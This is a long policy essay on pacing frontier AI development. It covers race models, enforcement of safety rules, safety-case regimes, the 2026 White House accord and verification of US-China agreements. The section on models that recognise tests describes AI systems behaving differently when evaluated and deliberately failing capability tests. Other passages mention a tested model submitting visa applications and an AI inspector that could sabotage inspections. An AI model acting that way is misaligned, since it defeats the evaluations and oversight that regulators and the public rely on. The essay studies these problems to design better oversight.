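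One company acting alone can't replace the common rule either. If it cuts its capability research to 0.06%, its two rivals cut theirs from 50% to 35% and the risk falls to 57%. That fall is 27% of the reduction the rule would achieve. A milder cut to 10% achieves 30% of the reduction that the same limit would achieve if it applied to all three companies.

Much of the danger comes from the competition itself. The risk would be 49% if a head start mattered half as much, and 81% if it mattered twice as much. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) similarly finds that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead has a large effect on who wins. The number of competitors also matters. In Gan's model, the risk is 53% with two companies, 75% with three, and 81% with four or five. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de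 Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that when the same resources are divided among more companies, less goes to safety and more to speed. Beyond a certain number of companies, they race even though they expect success to leave them worse off.

Gan also considers what would happen if every company published its capability findings immediately. Each company's research would then advance all of them together, so none could get ahead and each would take the whole hazard into account. They would slow to the coordinated pace without a rule requiring it. In practice, companies publish late and keep some findings private, and foreign rivals would also read what was published.

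### What coordination is worth as safety research improves

Gan then varies the safety yield while keeping the prize and the underlying dangers the same. The table's last column is the risk when companies race minus the risk under the common rule.

| Safety yield, relative to Gan's main scenario | Capability research when racing | Risk if companies stayed at 50% | Risk when racing | Risk under the common rule | Value of coordination, percentage points |
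|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 95% | 85.7% | 89.1% | 7.4% | 81.7 |
| 1 | 50% | 75.0% | 75.0% | 5.8% | 69.2 |
| 1.25 | 61% | 63.0% | 66.1% | 4.9% | 61.2 |
| 1.5 | 78% | 51.1% | 59.1% | 4.3% | 54.8 |
| 2 | 95% | 31.6% | 44.0% | 3.5% | 40.5 |

In this model, when safety research yields more than it does in the main scenario, companies respond by racing faster. Knowledge accumulates quickly, so less hazard remains for an extra month of research to remove, and the month is no longer worth the lower odds of winning. At 1.25 times the main scenario's yield, the risk would fall by 12 points if companies kept the same pace, but the faster race cancels 3 of those points. Across the higher yields, it cancels 26% to 34% of the reduction in risk, so better techniques still make the world safer overall.

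Developers react in the opposite way to an increase between the two lowest yields in the table. At a yield of 0.75, a month of delay never removes enough hazard to be worthwhile, so developers race as fast as they can. When the yield rises to 1, they cut capability research from 95% to 50%, which accounts for about 6 of the 14 points by which the risk falls. The same improvement in safety research can therefore make developers more patient when that research is poor and less patient when it is already good.

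The value of coordination falls from 81.7 points to 40.5 as the yield rises, so better research and the common rule are substitutes over this range. At a yield of zero, the rule has no value, because delay only adds exposure and even companies acting together would go as fast as possible. The value must therefore rise from zero to 81.7 before it falls, so research and the rule are complements when research is poor. Nobody knows at what yield they become substitutes. Gan found no equilibrium in which all three companies behave alike at half the main scenario's yield, so the model does not give a value there.

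The zero applies only to rules about pace, not to a permanent ban, because every company in the model eventually completes the takeoff.

The common rule removes about 92% of the risk at every yield in the table, so its proportional effect hardly depends on the yield. In percentage points, better research makes the rule less valuable, but it is still far from unnecessary within this range. Even at twice the yield, the rule prevents 40.5 points of risk, whereas doubling the yield prevents 31 points when companies race. All these numbers assume a 75% risk at full speed. If that risk is 25%, the rule prevents 21 points at the corresponding yield.

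### Why the models disagree

Faster safety progress favours restraint in Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, but in Gan's model it mostly encourages speed. The main reason is that progress means different things in the two models. In Fudenberg and Koh's model there is no danger below a threshold, and faster safety research lets companies grow more quickly while staying below it. In Gan's model no level of capability is completely safe. Research lowers the hazard at every level, so each improvement reduces the harm that further delay could prevent. When Fudenberg and Koh lower the hazard above their threshold, they also find that racing becomes more attractive.

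A funder might therefore want to know which kind of progress a project would produce. A method for showing that systems up to a certain level are safe would move the threshold. Better containment might reduce the damage from systems that nobody has shown to be safe, which would give companies less reason to wait. Both are useful if companies will race anyway.

The models also give companies different opportunities to cooperate. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies can watch each other and change speed at any time, so one can hold back expecting the other to do the same, and return to racing if it doesn't. In Gan's model, companies choose only once, so none can reward a rival for restraint. Gan's model probably exaggerates the need for a binding rule if real companies can observe each other well, while Fudenberg and Koh's basic model exaggerates the chances of voluntary restraint if they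 can't.

The models also differ in how long the danger lasts. Gan's model includes no danger after the takeoff, so a company that hurries shortens the dangerous period. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a company that stays above the threshold faces danger indefinitely, which makes racing less attractive.

Neither model allows for companies offsetting better safety techniques by spending less on safety. For example, a company whose safety team became twice as productive might halve the team. Fudenberg and Koh's threshold advances at the same speed whatever the companies do, and Gan fixes the share of compute that goes to safety research. Both models also assume that companies know the hazard and care about a catastrophe only because it would end their own profits. Fudenberg and Koh point out that companies that cared about the harm to everyone else would find it easier to pace themselves.

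Neither model uses data on how AI companies have reacted to safer techniques. Gan calls his numbers an illustrative scenario, and the 26% to 34% that companies give back follows from the prize and hazards he assumed. An empirical estimate would need data on how companies changed their release dates and safety budgets when a particular safeguard became cheaper or more effective.

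## Whether rules can be enforced when danger is hard to measure

In the models above, companies know how dangerous their systems are and obey any common rule. A real regulator would know much less. Police can enforce a speed limit because a radar gun measures speed in the same units as the law, but no instrument measures how likely an AI system is to cause a catastrophe. Some safety techniques help estimate this likelihood and so make a law easier to enforce, but many don't.

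### The four parts of enforcement

To enforce a rule, a government has to state a standard, measure whether companies meet it, catch those that evade the measurement, and respond to violations.

| Part of enforcement | Techniques that help | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Stating a standard | Research on which abilities are dangerous; common test methods | The rule relies on words such as "adequate" that nobody can test |
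| Measuring compliance | Evaluations, interpretability, attempts to break safeguards | The test measures something other than the danger |
| Catching evasion | Tamper-proof records of training and internal use; ways to detect a model that hides its abilities | The company shows inspectors a different model from the one it uses |
| Responding | Ways to stop a running system; security for model weights | The authority acts too late or not at all |

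Security matters for the response because an order to withdraw a model achieves little once someone has stolen a copy.

A company is penalized for a violation only if all four of these parts work. If each works 80% of the time, independently of the others, 41% of violations lead to a penalty (0.8⁴). A better test that made measurement 95% reliable would increase this to 49%. But if the authority acts on only 20% of the violations it finds, the same test increases the figure from 10% to 12%. The test therefore helps about four times as much when the authority acts on 80% of the violations it finds. In the earlier example where safety cost 40% of a project's value, the law worked only if inspectors caught 70% of violations. To reach that rate, each of the four parts would have to work about 91% of the time.

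### Making a system safe and showing that it is safe

A new training method can make a model much safer without giving an inspector any way to see the difference. If one company uses the method and another doesn't, but both models pass the same tests, the inspector has to treat them alike. Carlsmith is right to separate safety progress from risk evaluation, because only risk evaluation helps an inspector directly.

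Safer training helps indirectly by making a demanding test easier to pass. Suppose the law allows a model to misbehave in at most one task in 1,000. To be 95% confident that a model meets this standard, an inspector has to watch it complete about 3,000 tasks without misbehaving. A model that misbehaves once in 2,000 tasks complies with the law but has only a 22% chance of passing. If better training reduces its misbehaviour to once in 30,000 tasks, its chance rises to 90%. The regulator can then keep the strict test without blocking many models that comply.

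This calculation assumes that the test resembles real use and that the model behaves the same way in both. That assumption is harder to meet for rare disasters, because nobody can safely stage the situations that matter most, such as a real opportunity to take over a data centre. Rare failures also require many tests. A standard of one failure in a million tasks would require about 3 million test tasks.

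Some safety claims are also harder to inspect than others. If a company says its model is incapable of serious harm, an inspector can give the model dangerous tasks and expert help, and see whether it still fails. The inspector also has to make sure that the model isn't failing on purpose. More capable models will succeed at some of these tasks. The company then has to argue that the model is not inclined to do harm, or that safeguards would stop it. An inspector can check a safeguard by attacking it, but a model's inclinations are much harder to test.

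### When a model recognises the test

Testing a model's inclinations is especially difficult if it can tell that it is being tested. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026. Its system card, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), describes more signs of this awareness than before. *Pacing will look great in most worlds* (Iyer, 2026) collects similar findings about an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra, and about Anthropic's models. In one case, spontaneous mentions of being tested became rarer while the ability to identify tests when researchers asked afterwards improved, so counting only the mentions would have made the problem seem to be shrinking.

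A model that recognises a test may still behave just as well outside it, but passing the test no longer shows this. To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose an inspector initially thinks there is a 20% chance that a model is dangerous. Safe models always pass the test. Dangerous models always pass if they recognise it, and fail 95% of the time if they don't. If dangerous models can't recognise the test, a pass lowers the inspector's estimate from 20% to about 1%. If they always recognise it, a pass leaves the estimate at 20%.

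| How often dangerous models recognise the test | How often dangerous models pass | Chance that a model that passed is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 5% | 1.2% |
| 10% | 14.5% | 3.5% |
| 50% | 52.5% | 11.6% |
| 90% | 90.5% | 18.5% |

In the last row the inspector has learned almost nothing. The results might even look encouraging, because more models pass than before.

Inspectors can make tests more realistic, examine the model's internal activity, or watch what it does in real use. These methods usually require more access to the company than an ordinary test, so the company has to cooperate or the law has to compel it. A law that named one test would also become less effective as models improved, so it would be safer for the law to describe the danger and let an agency replace outdated tests.

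### How research can raise the legal standard

Research also affects which standards a government is willing to set. The AI researcher Andrew Critch argues that technical work can make a demand on companies legitimate by showing that they can meet it. People might demand, for example, that AI systems treat them fairly or don't cause human extinction. If researchers foresee the demand and work out how to fulfil it, companies can no longer object that meeting it is impossible, and everyone can see that it is likely to become a legal or professional standard.

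This argument leads Critch to rate research on interpretability and on holding AI systems accountable at 8 out of 10 for its usefulness against existential risks, but research on teaching AI systems people's preferences at only 1 out of 10. He expects companies to do the preference research anyway, because they already have a strong commercial reason to build products that understand what customers want. The low rating is easier to dispute than the high ones, because companies may stop this work once customers are satisfied, which could happen long before a very capable system is safe.

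Opponents of a law can also use the converse of Critch's argument to say that the law should wait until someone has shown how to meet its demands, even when the danger is urgent. A government that imposed those demands anyway would in effect be prohibiting the technology.

Amodei relies on a commercial version of the same idea, which he calls the "Race to the Top". A company shows that a responsible practice is possible, and market pressure leads others to copy it. He asks people who join Anthropic to tell the companies they turned down which Anthropic practices persuaded them. He says that after a few such messages, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) likes this effect but suspects that some candidates name a practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it. He also thinks that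 the standard Anthropic is aiming for is still far too low, and that its effort to lead the industry makes everyone develop AI faster.

A law that refers to the state of the art can become stricter automatically as research improves. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk (roughly, the most capable ones) to evaluate them with protocols and tools "reflecting the state of the art". Signatories to the code of practice that accompanies the law commit to a state-of-the-art framework for safety and security. Suppose the best available test finds 60% of dangerous models and researchers then develop one that finds 90%. A company that does only the minimum could keep using the old test if the law named it, but would have to switch under a state-of-the-art clause, so the law and the research are complements.

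A clause that requires companies to use the state of the art is weak because the best available method may still be bad. Even if the best test finds only 10% of dangerous models, a company that uses it has met its duty. Lawyers can also argue about whether a method that worked on a small model in a laboratory counts as the state of the art. And a company that discovers an expensive new test has a reason to keep it private, because publishing it might raise the company's own obligations, although it would raise its rivals' too.

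### What is in force at the end of 2026

California, New York and now Illinois have laws that require companies to publish safety frameworks. According to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), all three laws also cover incident reporting. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes California's approach as letting companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, while government bodies check their claims. This suits a field in which companies hold much of the expertise and a fixed rule would soon be out of date, but it also means that companies largely write the standard themselves. One choice still open to California is how detailed the frameworks must be. This will matter a lot for enforcement, because a company can hardly violate a vague framework.

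The federal government has relied on promises. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists its four layers:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including risks from cyberattacks and from biological and chemical weapons. They should also keep models from hacking other systems.
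2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company deals with what they find.

The accord creates no legal duties, though it says that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no means of enforcement. Trump called the commitments morally binding, said that such complex models are very hard for outsiders to inspect, and expected federal agencies to catch those who misuse them.

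In December the companies agreed to dates, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to hold a meeting of the board committee. The auditors are therefore due to be hired a month before the standards are due, and they have no deadline for finishing their work. The Chinese technology news site IT之家 reports in *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026) that the government and the companies have not yet fully defined the "key areas" that the controls are supposed to monitor.

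All four layers concern measurement and repair inside the company. Even if they worked well, a company that ignored its auditor would face only embarrassment. Measurement isn't always the weak point, since a company can also fail to act on problems its staff have noticed. Duball cites a New York Times report that OpenAI ignored staff concerns about the cybersecurity of its models months before the Hugging Face attack.

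So far, the government has responded only after incidents. Gold (2026) reports in *Trump AI directive sparks questions* that the task force overseeing the accord took its first "action" after a model Anthropic was testing submitted visa applications. Lawsuits also come afterwards. OpenAI faces a class action over the Hugging Face attack, which could make other companies more careful. But a company can't pay for a disaster that costs more than the company is worth, and after the worst disasters there would be nobody to sue. Amodei wants regulation in addition to liability, and Mowshowitz agrees that liability alone is not enough because the incentives are misaligned.

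Embedded evaluators, the outsiders with employee-like access in Amodei's plan, go further than the accord in catching evasion. Unlike an auditor who only receives a finished report, they can see models that a company uses internally but hasn't released, and compare what it tells the public with what its staff do. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators. Amodei's proposed federal law, as Lifland quotes it, would require every frontier company to admit them, and they would judge whether its safety practices are adequate and operate as described. Until such a law passes, a company that dislikes its evaluators' conclusions can end the arrangement.

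OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it has introduced safety cases, and that it reviews a model before moving it from research to staff use and again before release. With a safety case, someone has to set out why the model is safe instead of only reporting that no test found a problem. But OpenAI still judges its own arguments, and the next step would be to let outsiders reject them.

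### Stopping development until auditors are satisfied

Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, describes a regime in which a company must argue convincingly, before deploying a model, that the model will not cause harm or escape human control. Third-party auditors examine the argument. If they find it unconvincing, the company must halt development until it has dealt with their concerns.

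A safety-case regime is attractive because doubt counts against the company. The model in the table above that passed a test which dangerous models recognise half the time still has an 11.6% chance of being dangerous. An auditor who insists on a risk below 1% would reject it, but a government that had to show a model was more likely dangerous than safe before blocking it would have to let it through. A safety-case regime also rewards research, since a company that finds a better way to demonstrate safety can move ahead sooner.

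Westover's main objection is that nobody currently knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. He thinks auditors would be more likely to approve dangerous models than to reject every case and stop development. The arguments would be complicated and rest on contested judgements, and the companies and others would press hard for progress to continue. Companies would then go on much as before, but with official approval. The danger is greater if companies choose and pay their own auditors, because an auditor who often rejects models may lose the work.

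If nobody can write down what a good safety case looks like, auditors may favour some companies for reasons unrelated to safety. Westover also lists the risk that auditors hold development back for too long and an adversary builds powerful AI first.

The strength of his main objection depends on how much certainty the auditors demand. To lower an estimated risk from 20% to 1%, they need evidence that is about 25 times as likely if the model is safe as if it is dangerous. Lowering it to 0.1% requires a ratio of about 250. The test in the table gives a ratio of 20 if dangerous models never recognise it, but only about 2 if they recognise it half the time. More tests help only if a dangerous model that passes one is still likely to fail another. The objection applies less to misuse than to loss of control, because testers can attack a filter themselves and see whether they get past it.

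Some of Westover's objections would remain even if auditors could measure danger perfectly. He imagines a magic box that reveals whether deploying a particular model would directly cause harm. If a company stopped only when the box revealed such harm, thieves could still steal its algorithms or an unreleased model, and might then deploy a dangerous system. The company might also start to stop too late, even if it knew exactly where the danger began. Companies would have less reason to release models or run them on risky tests, so the public would know less about what the models could do. Rivals are also more likely to believe a company that has already made sacrifices to slow down than one that promises to stop later.

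Geoffrey Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, raises a related doubt about promises to pause only under certain conditions. To keep such a promise, a company has to act on ambiguous evidence, including evidence about what its competitors will do, and he thinks companies tend not to do that. He is writing about voluntary pauses, where the company itself decides whether the conditions hold. The doubt is weaker when an outside body with legal powers decides, but its evidence would be just as ambiguous.

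Amodei prefers rules that respond to risk. He would require companies to assess risks whenever they start training a new frontier model or using it internally. Government agencies, or testers they license, would then examine the model. The government could block a release, or even internal training and use, if the risk to the public was unacceptable. It would have to follow a defined procedure to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. This would help against favouritism, but it wouldn't provide missing evidence about how dangerous a model is.

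Lifland, who gave Westover feedback on his essay, nevertheless supports the testing requirements, the embedded evaluators and the power to block. He doubts that today's science of risk assessment can avoid contested judgements, but he thinks a government with this power would be better than companies weighing the risks of their own work on the public's behalf. Westover wants governments to develop risk assessment into a mature science, but to slow development without waiting for that. So he and Lifland disagree with Amodei more about whether blocking dangerous models should be the main way to control the pace of development than about whether governments should have that power.

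For that purpose, Westover prefers rules that an inspector can check without judging danger, such as limits on compute for AI research or a six-month wait before companies use a new model for that research. Amodei has proposed a similar wait of 60 to 90 days, which Lifland expects would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. A date is much easier to check than a safety case. But Amodei's version applies only to models with "significantly greater capabilities", so someone still has to measure capabilities and decide what counts as significant. A company could try to avoid the wait by making many small improvements, and Lifland's estimate assumes that the rule covers them all.

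A fixed wait also delays safe models as long as dangerous ones, so a company gains nothing by proving that its model is safe. A safety-case regime would let that company proceed, which gives regulators a reason to keep working on safety cases even if they don't yet trust them to set the pace. Leicht (2026) warns in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that nobody yet knows what pacing means in practice. He expects governments to try it soon anyway, as incidents and rapid progress alarm them. He thinks they will adopt a flawed version if nobody has worked out the definitions and the means of enforcement by then.

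## Verifying restraint between countries

In an agreement between the United States and China, each country would have to find out for itself whether the other was complying, and early enough to respond. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) points out that nations might be much more likely to agree on rules they can reliably verify. The history of nuclear test bans shows how far improvements in detection can help.

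### How seismology changed the nuclear test ban

In 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union began negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. A test in the atmosphere spreads radioactive debris that distant countries can collect. An underground test may leave little more than a tremor, and thousands of similar tremors occur naturally every year. Experts from both sides concluded that a network of about 180 stations could monitor a ban on explosions down to about 5 kilotons, a third the size of the Hiroshima bomb. New data from American tests soon showed that this estimate was too optimistic. The physicist Albert Latter also calculated that a country could muffle a test by conducting it in a huge underground cavity.

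Inspectors could settle doubts by visiting the site of a suspicious tremor and drilling for radioactive material. The United States first wanted about 20 such visits a year in the Soviet Union, but had reduced this to seven by 1963. The Soviet Union, which suspected that inspectors would spy, offered two or three. The treaty of 1963 banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each side could monitor from outside the other's territory. Underground tests remained legal as long as no debris crossed a border. Besides the difficulty of detection, a ban on underground tests faced resistance from weapons scientists and military leaders on both sides, who wanted to keep testing.

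Better seismology reduced the number of inspections a nuclear test ban needed, because it made each inspection more likely to find a hidden test. Suppose 100 earthquakes a year in some country look like explosions, and its government hides one test among them. Inspecting seven of these events at random gives a 7% chance of finding the test. If seismologists can rule out all but ten of the earthquakes, seven inspections have a 64% chance, and three have a 27% chance.

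Seismologists got better at telling explosions from earthquakes. In the early 1960s the United States paid for about 120 standard seismographs in some 60 countries. Researchers found that an explosion produces weaker surface waves than an earthquake that sends equally strong waves through the Earth's interior. They also learned to estimate more accurately how deep a tremor started, and a tremor that started far below the reach of any borehole can't be an explosion.

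Measuring the size of an explosion was a separate problem. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, and in the 1980s the US government accused the Soviet Union of exceeding the limit. Many seismologists thought the government was overestimating the size of Soviet tests, because the rock under the main Soviet test site carries seismic waves better than the rock under Nevada. In 1988 each side measured an explosion at the other's test site with its own instruments. The 1974 treaty came into force in 1990 with new rules for verification.

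The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans all nuclear explosions. The plan for its monitoring network calls for 321 stations, of which 170 are seismic. The others detect sound in the oceans and the atmosphere or sample the air for radioactive material. Engineers designed the network to detect explosions of about 1 kiloton anywhere in the world, unless someone takes steps to hide them. In 2006 the network detected North Korea's first test, which was probably smaller than 1 kiloton.

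Thirty years later the treaty is still not in force, because all 44 countries it names must ratify it first. The US Senate rejected it in 1999, Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023, and India, Pakistan and North Korea never signed. Some opponents in the Senate argued that very small tests could escape detection. Others said the United States might need tests to keep its weapons reliable, and no improvement in seismology can resolve that objection. The monitoring network already operates, but on-site inspections can't begin until the treaty comes into force.

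### What outsiders can observe about AI

An AI agreement could draw on several kinds of evidence, and they vary a lot in quality.

| Activity | What others can observe | What can stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Making advanced chips | The output of a few large factories | Where smuggled or resold chips end up |
| Running a large data centre | Buildings, cooling equipment, power lines | What the chips are computing |
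| A large training run at a declared site | Power use, network traffic, records that inspectors can check | A run disguised as service to customers, if inspectors lack access |
| Small experiments | Very little from outside | Almost everything |
| Research on algorithms | Publications, hiring, reports from insiders | Unpublished ideas and results |

Seismographs can detect nuclear tests from outside a country. A satellite can find a large data centre, but it can't show whether the chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions. Most AI verification therefore requires access to the site, which the Soviet Union refused to allow for nuclear tests.

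*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) divides verification into checking declared uses of compute and making sure there are no undeclared ones. Inspectors could rerun part of the declared work on physically secured chips to see whether the results match. They could also estimate a data centre's total computation from its power use and check that the declared work adds up to that total. If a site declares enough work to fill 70% of its capacity but its power use indicates 90%, its owners have to explain the difference. The paper proposes six layers of such methods, including functions built into chips, and devices that intercept the data passing between chips, so that the system can still work if one layer fails.

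Much of this equipment isn't ready. Lifland and colleagues think auditors inside the companies, perhaps with software-based checks, would be enough for a domestic law, because companies probably won't tamper with hardware in their own data centres. A state might, so an agreement between states needs devices that are harder to tamper with, and Lifland and colleagues want governments to develop them quickly. If the United States and China agreed on a pause before these devices existed, each might have to shut down most of its AI chips for a while. With the devices, they could keep the chips running for customers and block only the training of new models, which would make the pause less disruptive.

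Inspecting declared sites doesn't reveal undeclared computing capacity, which Lifland and colleagues call "dark compute". Small amounts are almost impossible to find. According to an analysis cited in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026), developers made about half of the algorithmic improvements behind the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with less computing capacity than eight H100s, an Nvidia chip for AI. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. Power meters don't help much either, because in a data centre with 100,000 chips, a 1% error is equivalent to 1,000 chips, more than a hundred times what such an experiment needs.

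Larger tests are easier to notice, and developers still need them because many ideas that work in small experiments fail at a larger scale. An agreement could copy the 1963 treaty by limiting large training runs and allowing small experiments. But algorithms would keep improving, so developers would need less compute to reach a given capability. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, therefore also restricts some research.

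Verifying limits on research depends mostly on monitoring the people able to do it. Scher estimates that at most tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance the frontier, and lists 28 ways to check what they are doing. One is to reward whistleblowers. The US securities regulator gives them 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Another is a right to inspect any site at short notice, which the Chemical Weapons Convention includes but no country has ever used. Scher guesses that making the research illegal would reduce it to between 1% and 10% of its previous level, because most people and investors obey the law. But a ban would do little to stop a government that runs a secret project.

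Automated research may make restraint harder to verify, because AI researchers are easy to copy and easier to hide than human ones. But AI could also help inspectors. Scher suggests that an AI system could read all of a company's code and report only violations, so that foreign inspectors never see the company's trade secrets. Both countries would have to trust the system not to miss violations, be manipulated or sabotage the inspection, so progress in alignment would help with this kind of verification.

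### How long one country could wait

Without an agreement, a country can slow down only until its rival catches up. Lifland and colleagues estimate that the United States leads China by about four to eight months. They think China would need about a year to catch up if American development stopped, because Chinese companies make much of their progress by training on the outputs of American models and using American algorithms, and would have less to copy as the gap closed.

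*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) uses these estimates to model a leading country and a follower. The follower advances through its own research and by learning from the leader. With only its own steady research, it would close a six-month gap in six months. In a simple version of the model, closing that gap takes a year if about 80% of the follower's initial progress comes from learning from the leader. Nobody has measured this share. A one-year catch-up time would imply a share of 94% if the lead were four months, and 58% if it were eight.

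Gan puts the risk of a catastrophe somewhere in the world at 80% if both countries race. If the leader alone pauses for 12 months and keeps doing safety research, the risk falls to 29%. If both pause for 12 months, it falls to 27%, so an agreement adds very little in the first year. Its main benefit is that it permits longer pauses, which lower the risk to 7% after 24 months and 2.3% after 36.

Those figures assume that the danger ends everywhere as soon as one country completes the takeoff period. If the other country's development stays dangerous until it finishes too, a 24-month joint pause still leaves a risk of 79%. This assumption affects the risk far more than whether the leader pauses alone or both countries pause for the same length of time.

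Slowing down alone can also backfire. In this model, a monthly limit on risk lowers the danger from the leader's own AI but raises the world's total risk from 80% to 97% if the follower is racing. The limit delays the leader mostly near the end of the takeoff period, so the follower has time to catch up while both have very dangerous systems.

In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026), published by the research group Forethought, Avi Parrack argues that the American lead over China should be measured in AI compute, of which the US has about nine times as much, rather than in months. He estimates that a leading US company has about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart, which makes its research about 1.9 times as fast when their models are equally capable. The US company could therefore match its counterpart's pace with less than a third of its own compute and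 use the rest for safety, security and customers. Parrack also argues that a slower pace might not reduce overall speed much, because accidents have already forced OpenAI to pause training and cancel a release.

The two estimates are less consistent than they seem. In Gan's model, a catch-up time of one year implies that the follower's own research is only 13% as fast as the leader's would be at the same capability. Parrack's figures imply about 53%. When Gan raises the follower's speed to 42% and keeps the six-month gap, the follower catches up in 7.6 months instead of 12. If Parrack is right about research speed, a complete halt would be riskier for the United States than Lifland and colleagues think. A slowdown would be safer than a halt, because the leader keeps its lead if it advances as fast as the follower does through its own research.

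Parrack raises three objections to his own argument: China might pool its compute while the United States can't, export controls on chips might fail, and the United States might lose its lead by accident. The first could be serious, because if the Chinese company in his comparison had a quarter of China's compute, a project that pooled all of it would have 14% more than the leading US company. The United States could pool its compute too, but the government would have to persuade or force competing companies to cooperate. Parrack also warns that the lead would matter little if China can steal model weights or copy the algorithms. Better security would help. In Gan's model, halving the speed at which the follower learns from the leader extends the catch-up time from 12 months to about 15.

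### Why an agreement may get harder to keep

Longer pauses need an agreement, and each side must expect to catch the other if it cheats. Gan calculates when both countries would accept the cost of the monitoring this requires. The calculation gives each country these payoffs:

- 2.5 if both pause.
- 3.2 if it secretly advances and the other side doesn't respond in time.
- 1.0 if both race.
- 0.6 if it keeps waiting while the other side advances.

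Without monitoring, these payoffs create a prisoner's dilemma, so both countries race. With monitoring, a country that detects cheating in time restarts its own development, and both end up racing. If the chance of detecting cheating in time is p, the average payoff from cheating is 3.2 × (1 − p) + 1.0 × p. Complying has a payoff of 2.5, so cheating offers no advantage when p is at least 32%.

A country has to discover the cheating before its rival catches up. If monitors would uncover a secret programme at an average rate of m times a month, and have w months to do so, the chance of detection is 1 − e^(−m × w). To reach 32%, m × w has to be at least 0.383, so halving the time available doubles the monitoring required. Gan assumes that monitoring reduces each country's payoff by 27 × m. An agreement raises each country's payoff from 1.0 under racing to 2.5, so neither will accept monitoring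 that reduces its payoff by more than 1.5.

The time available to detect a secret programme shrinks during the pause because both countries keep adding chips while their best models stay the same. A programme that starts later has more compute, so it takes less time to reach the leader's level.

| Months since the pause began | Time the follower needs to catch up | Cost of enough monitoring | Would both accept it? |
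|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 months | 0.86 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.3 months | 1.01 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 1.20 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 1.46 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 1.80 | No |

The cost reaches 1.5 at month 18.9, when the follower could catch up in 6.9 months. After that, the countries could still deter cheating, but the cost would exceed what they gain from cooperation. Anyone looking only at their released models would see no change in the balance between the countries.

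Better technology can postpone this date. If monitoring costs half as much, the agreement can last until month 31.8, when too little of the planned 36-month pause remains for a cheater to catch up. If monitoring costs twice as much, the agreement can't begin. Verifying that both countries do equally good safety research moves the date to month 25.5, because it makes cooperation safer and therefore worth more. If restarting development takes two months after cheating is discovered, the agreement can last only until month 10.9.

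Rivals need better monitoring when they are more evenly matched. A follower with as much compute as the leader could close a six-month gap in 4.4 months, which is too little time for an agreement at the original cost. If better verification halved that cost, 3.5 months would be enough, so the rivals could at least start an agreement. The whole benefit of the agreement would then depend on better verification, because there would be no agreement without it.

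Negotiators could also limit new chips or shorten the pause. In the model, the time available stops shrinking if the follower's compute stops growing, so a chip limit would help as long as inspectors could count the chips. A shorter pause is easier to keep. If it ended after 24 months, a secret programme that started after about month 16 or 17 couldn't catch up in time.

The date of 18.9 months is only an illustration, because Gan chose the payoffs and the cost of monitoring without data. It changes a lot if the payoffs instead use the risks from the takeoff model, where a race has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe. With these risks, a leader that discovered cheating early on would rather keep waiting than join the race. Monitoring couldn't deter anyone at that stage, because the leader's threat to restart wouldn't be believable. The threat becomes believable only after six months of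 safety research, and the agreement can be supported only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

Even with the minimum monitoring needed to deter cheating, a country that cheats anyway has a 68% chance of not being caught in time. Monitoring also only turns the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, in which both countries may still race. The calculation assumes that monitors never raise false alarms and that the only drawback of monitoring is the resources it uses. Real inspections could also expose military secrets, which might be a bigger drawback than the spending on inspectors and equipment.

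### What the United States and China have agreed

Official talks about AI between the US and Chinese governments began in Geneva in May 2024. Later that year, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* says the Geneva talks did not continue after the change of administration in Washington. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) says the two countries went more than two years without an official dialogue, although Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to start one.

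The United States and China agreed at their Washington summit in September on a dialogue about the risks and benefits of AI and a communication channel for AI incidents. *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists both measures and says the next exchange in the dialogue is due in November. The White House announced the same two measures. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel, or what each side would tell the other.

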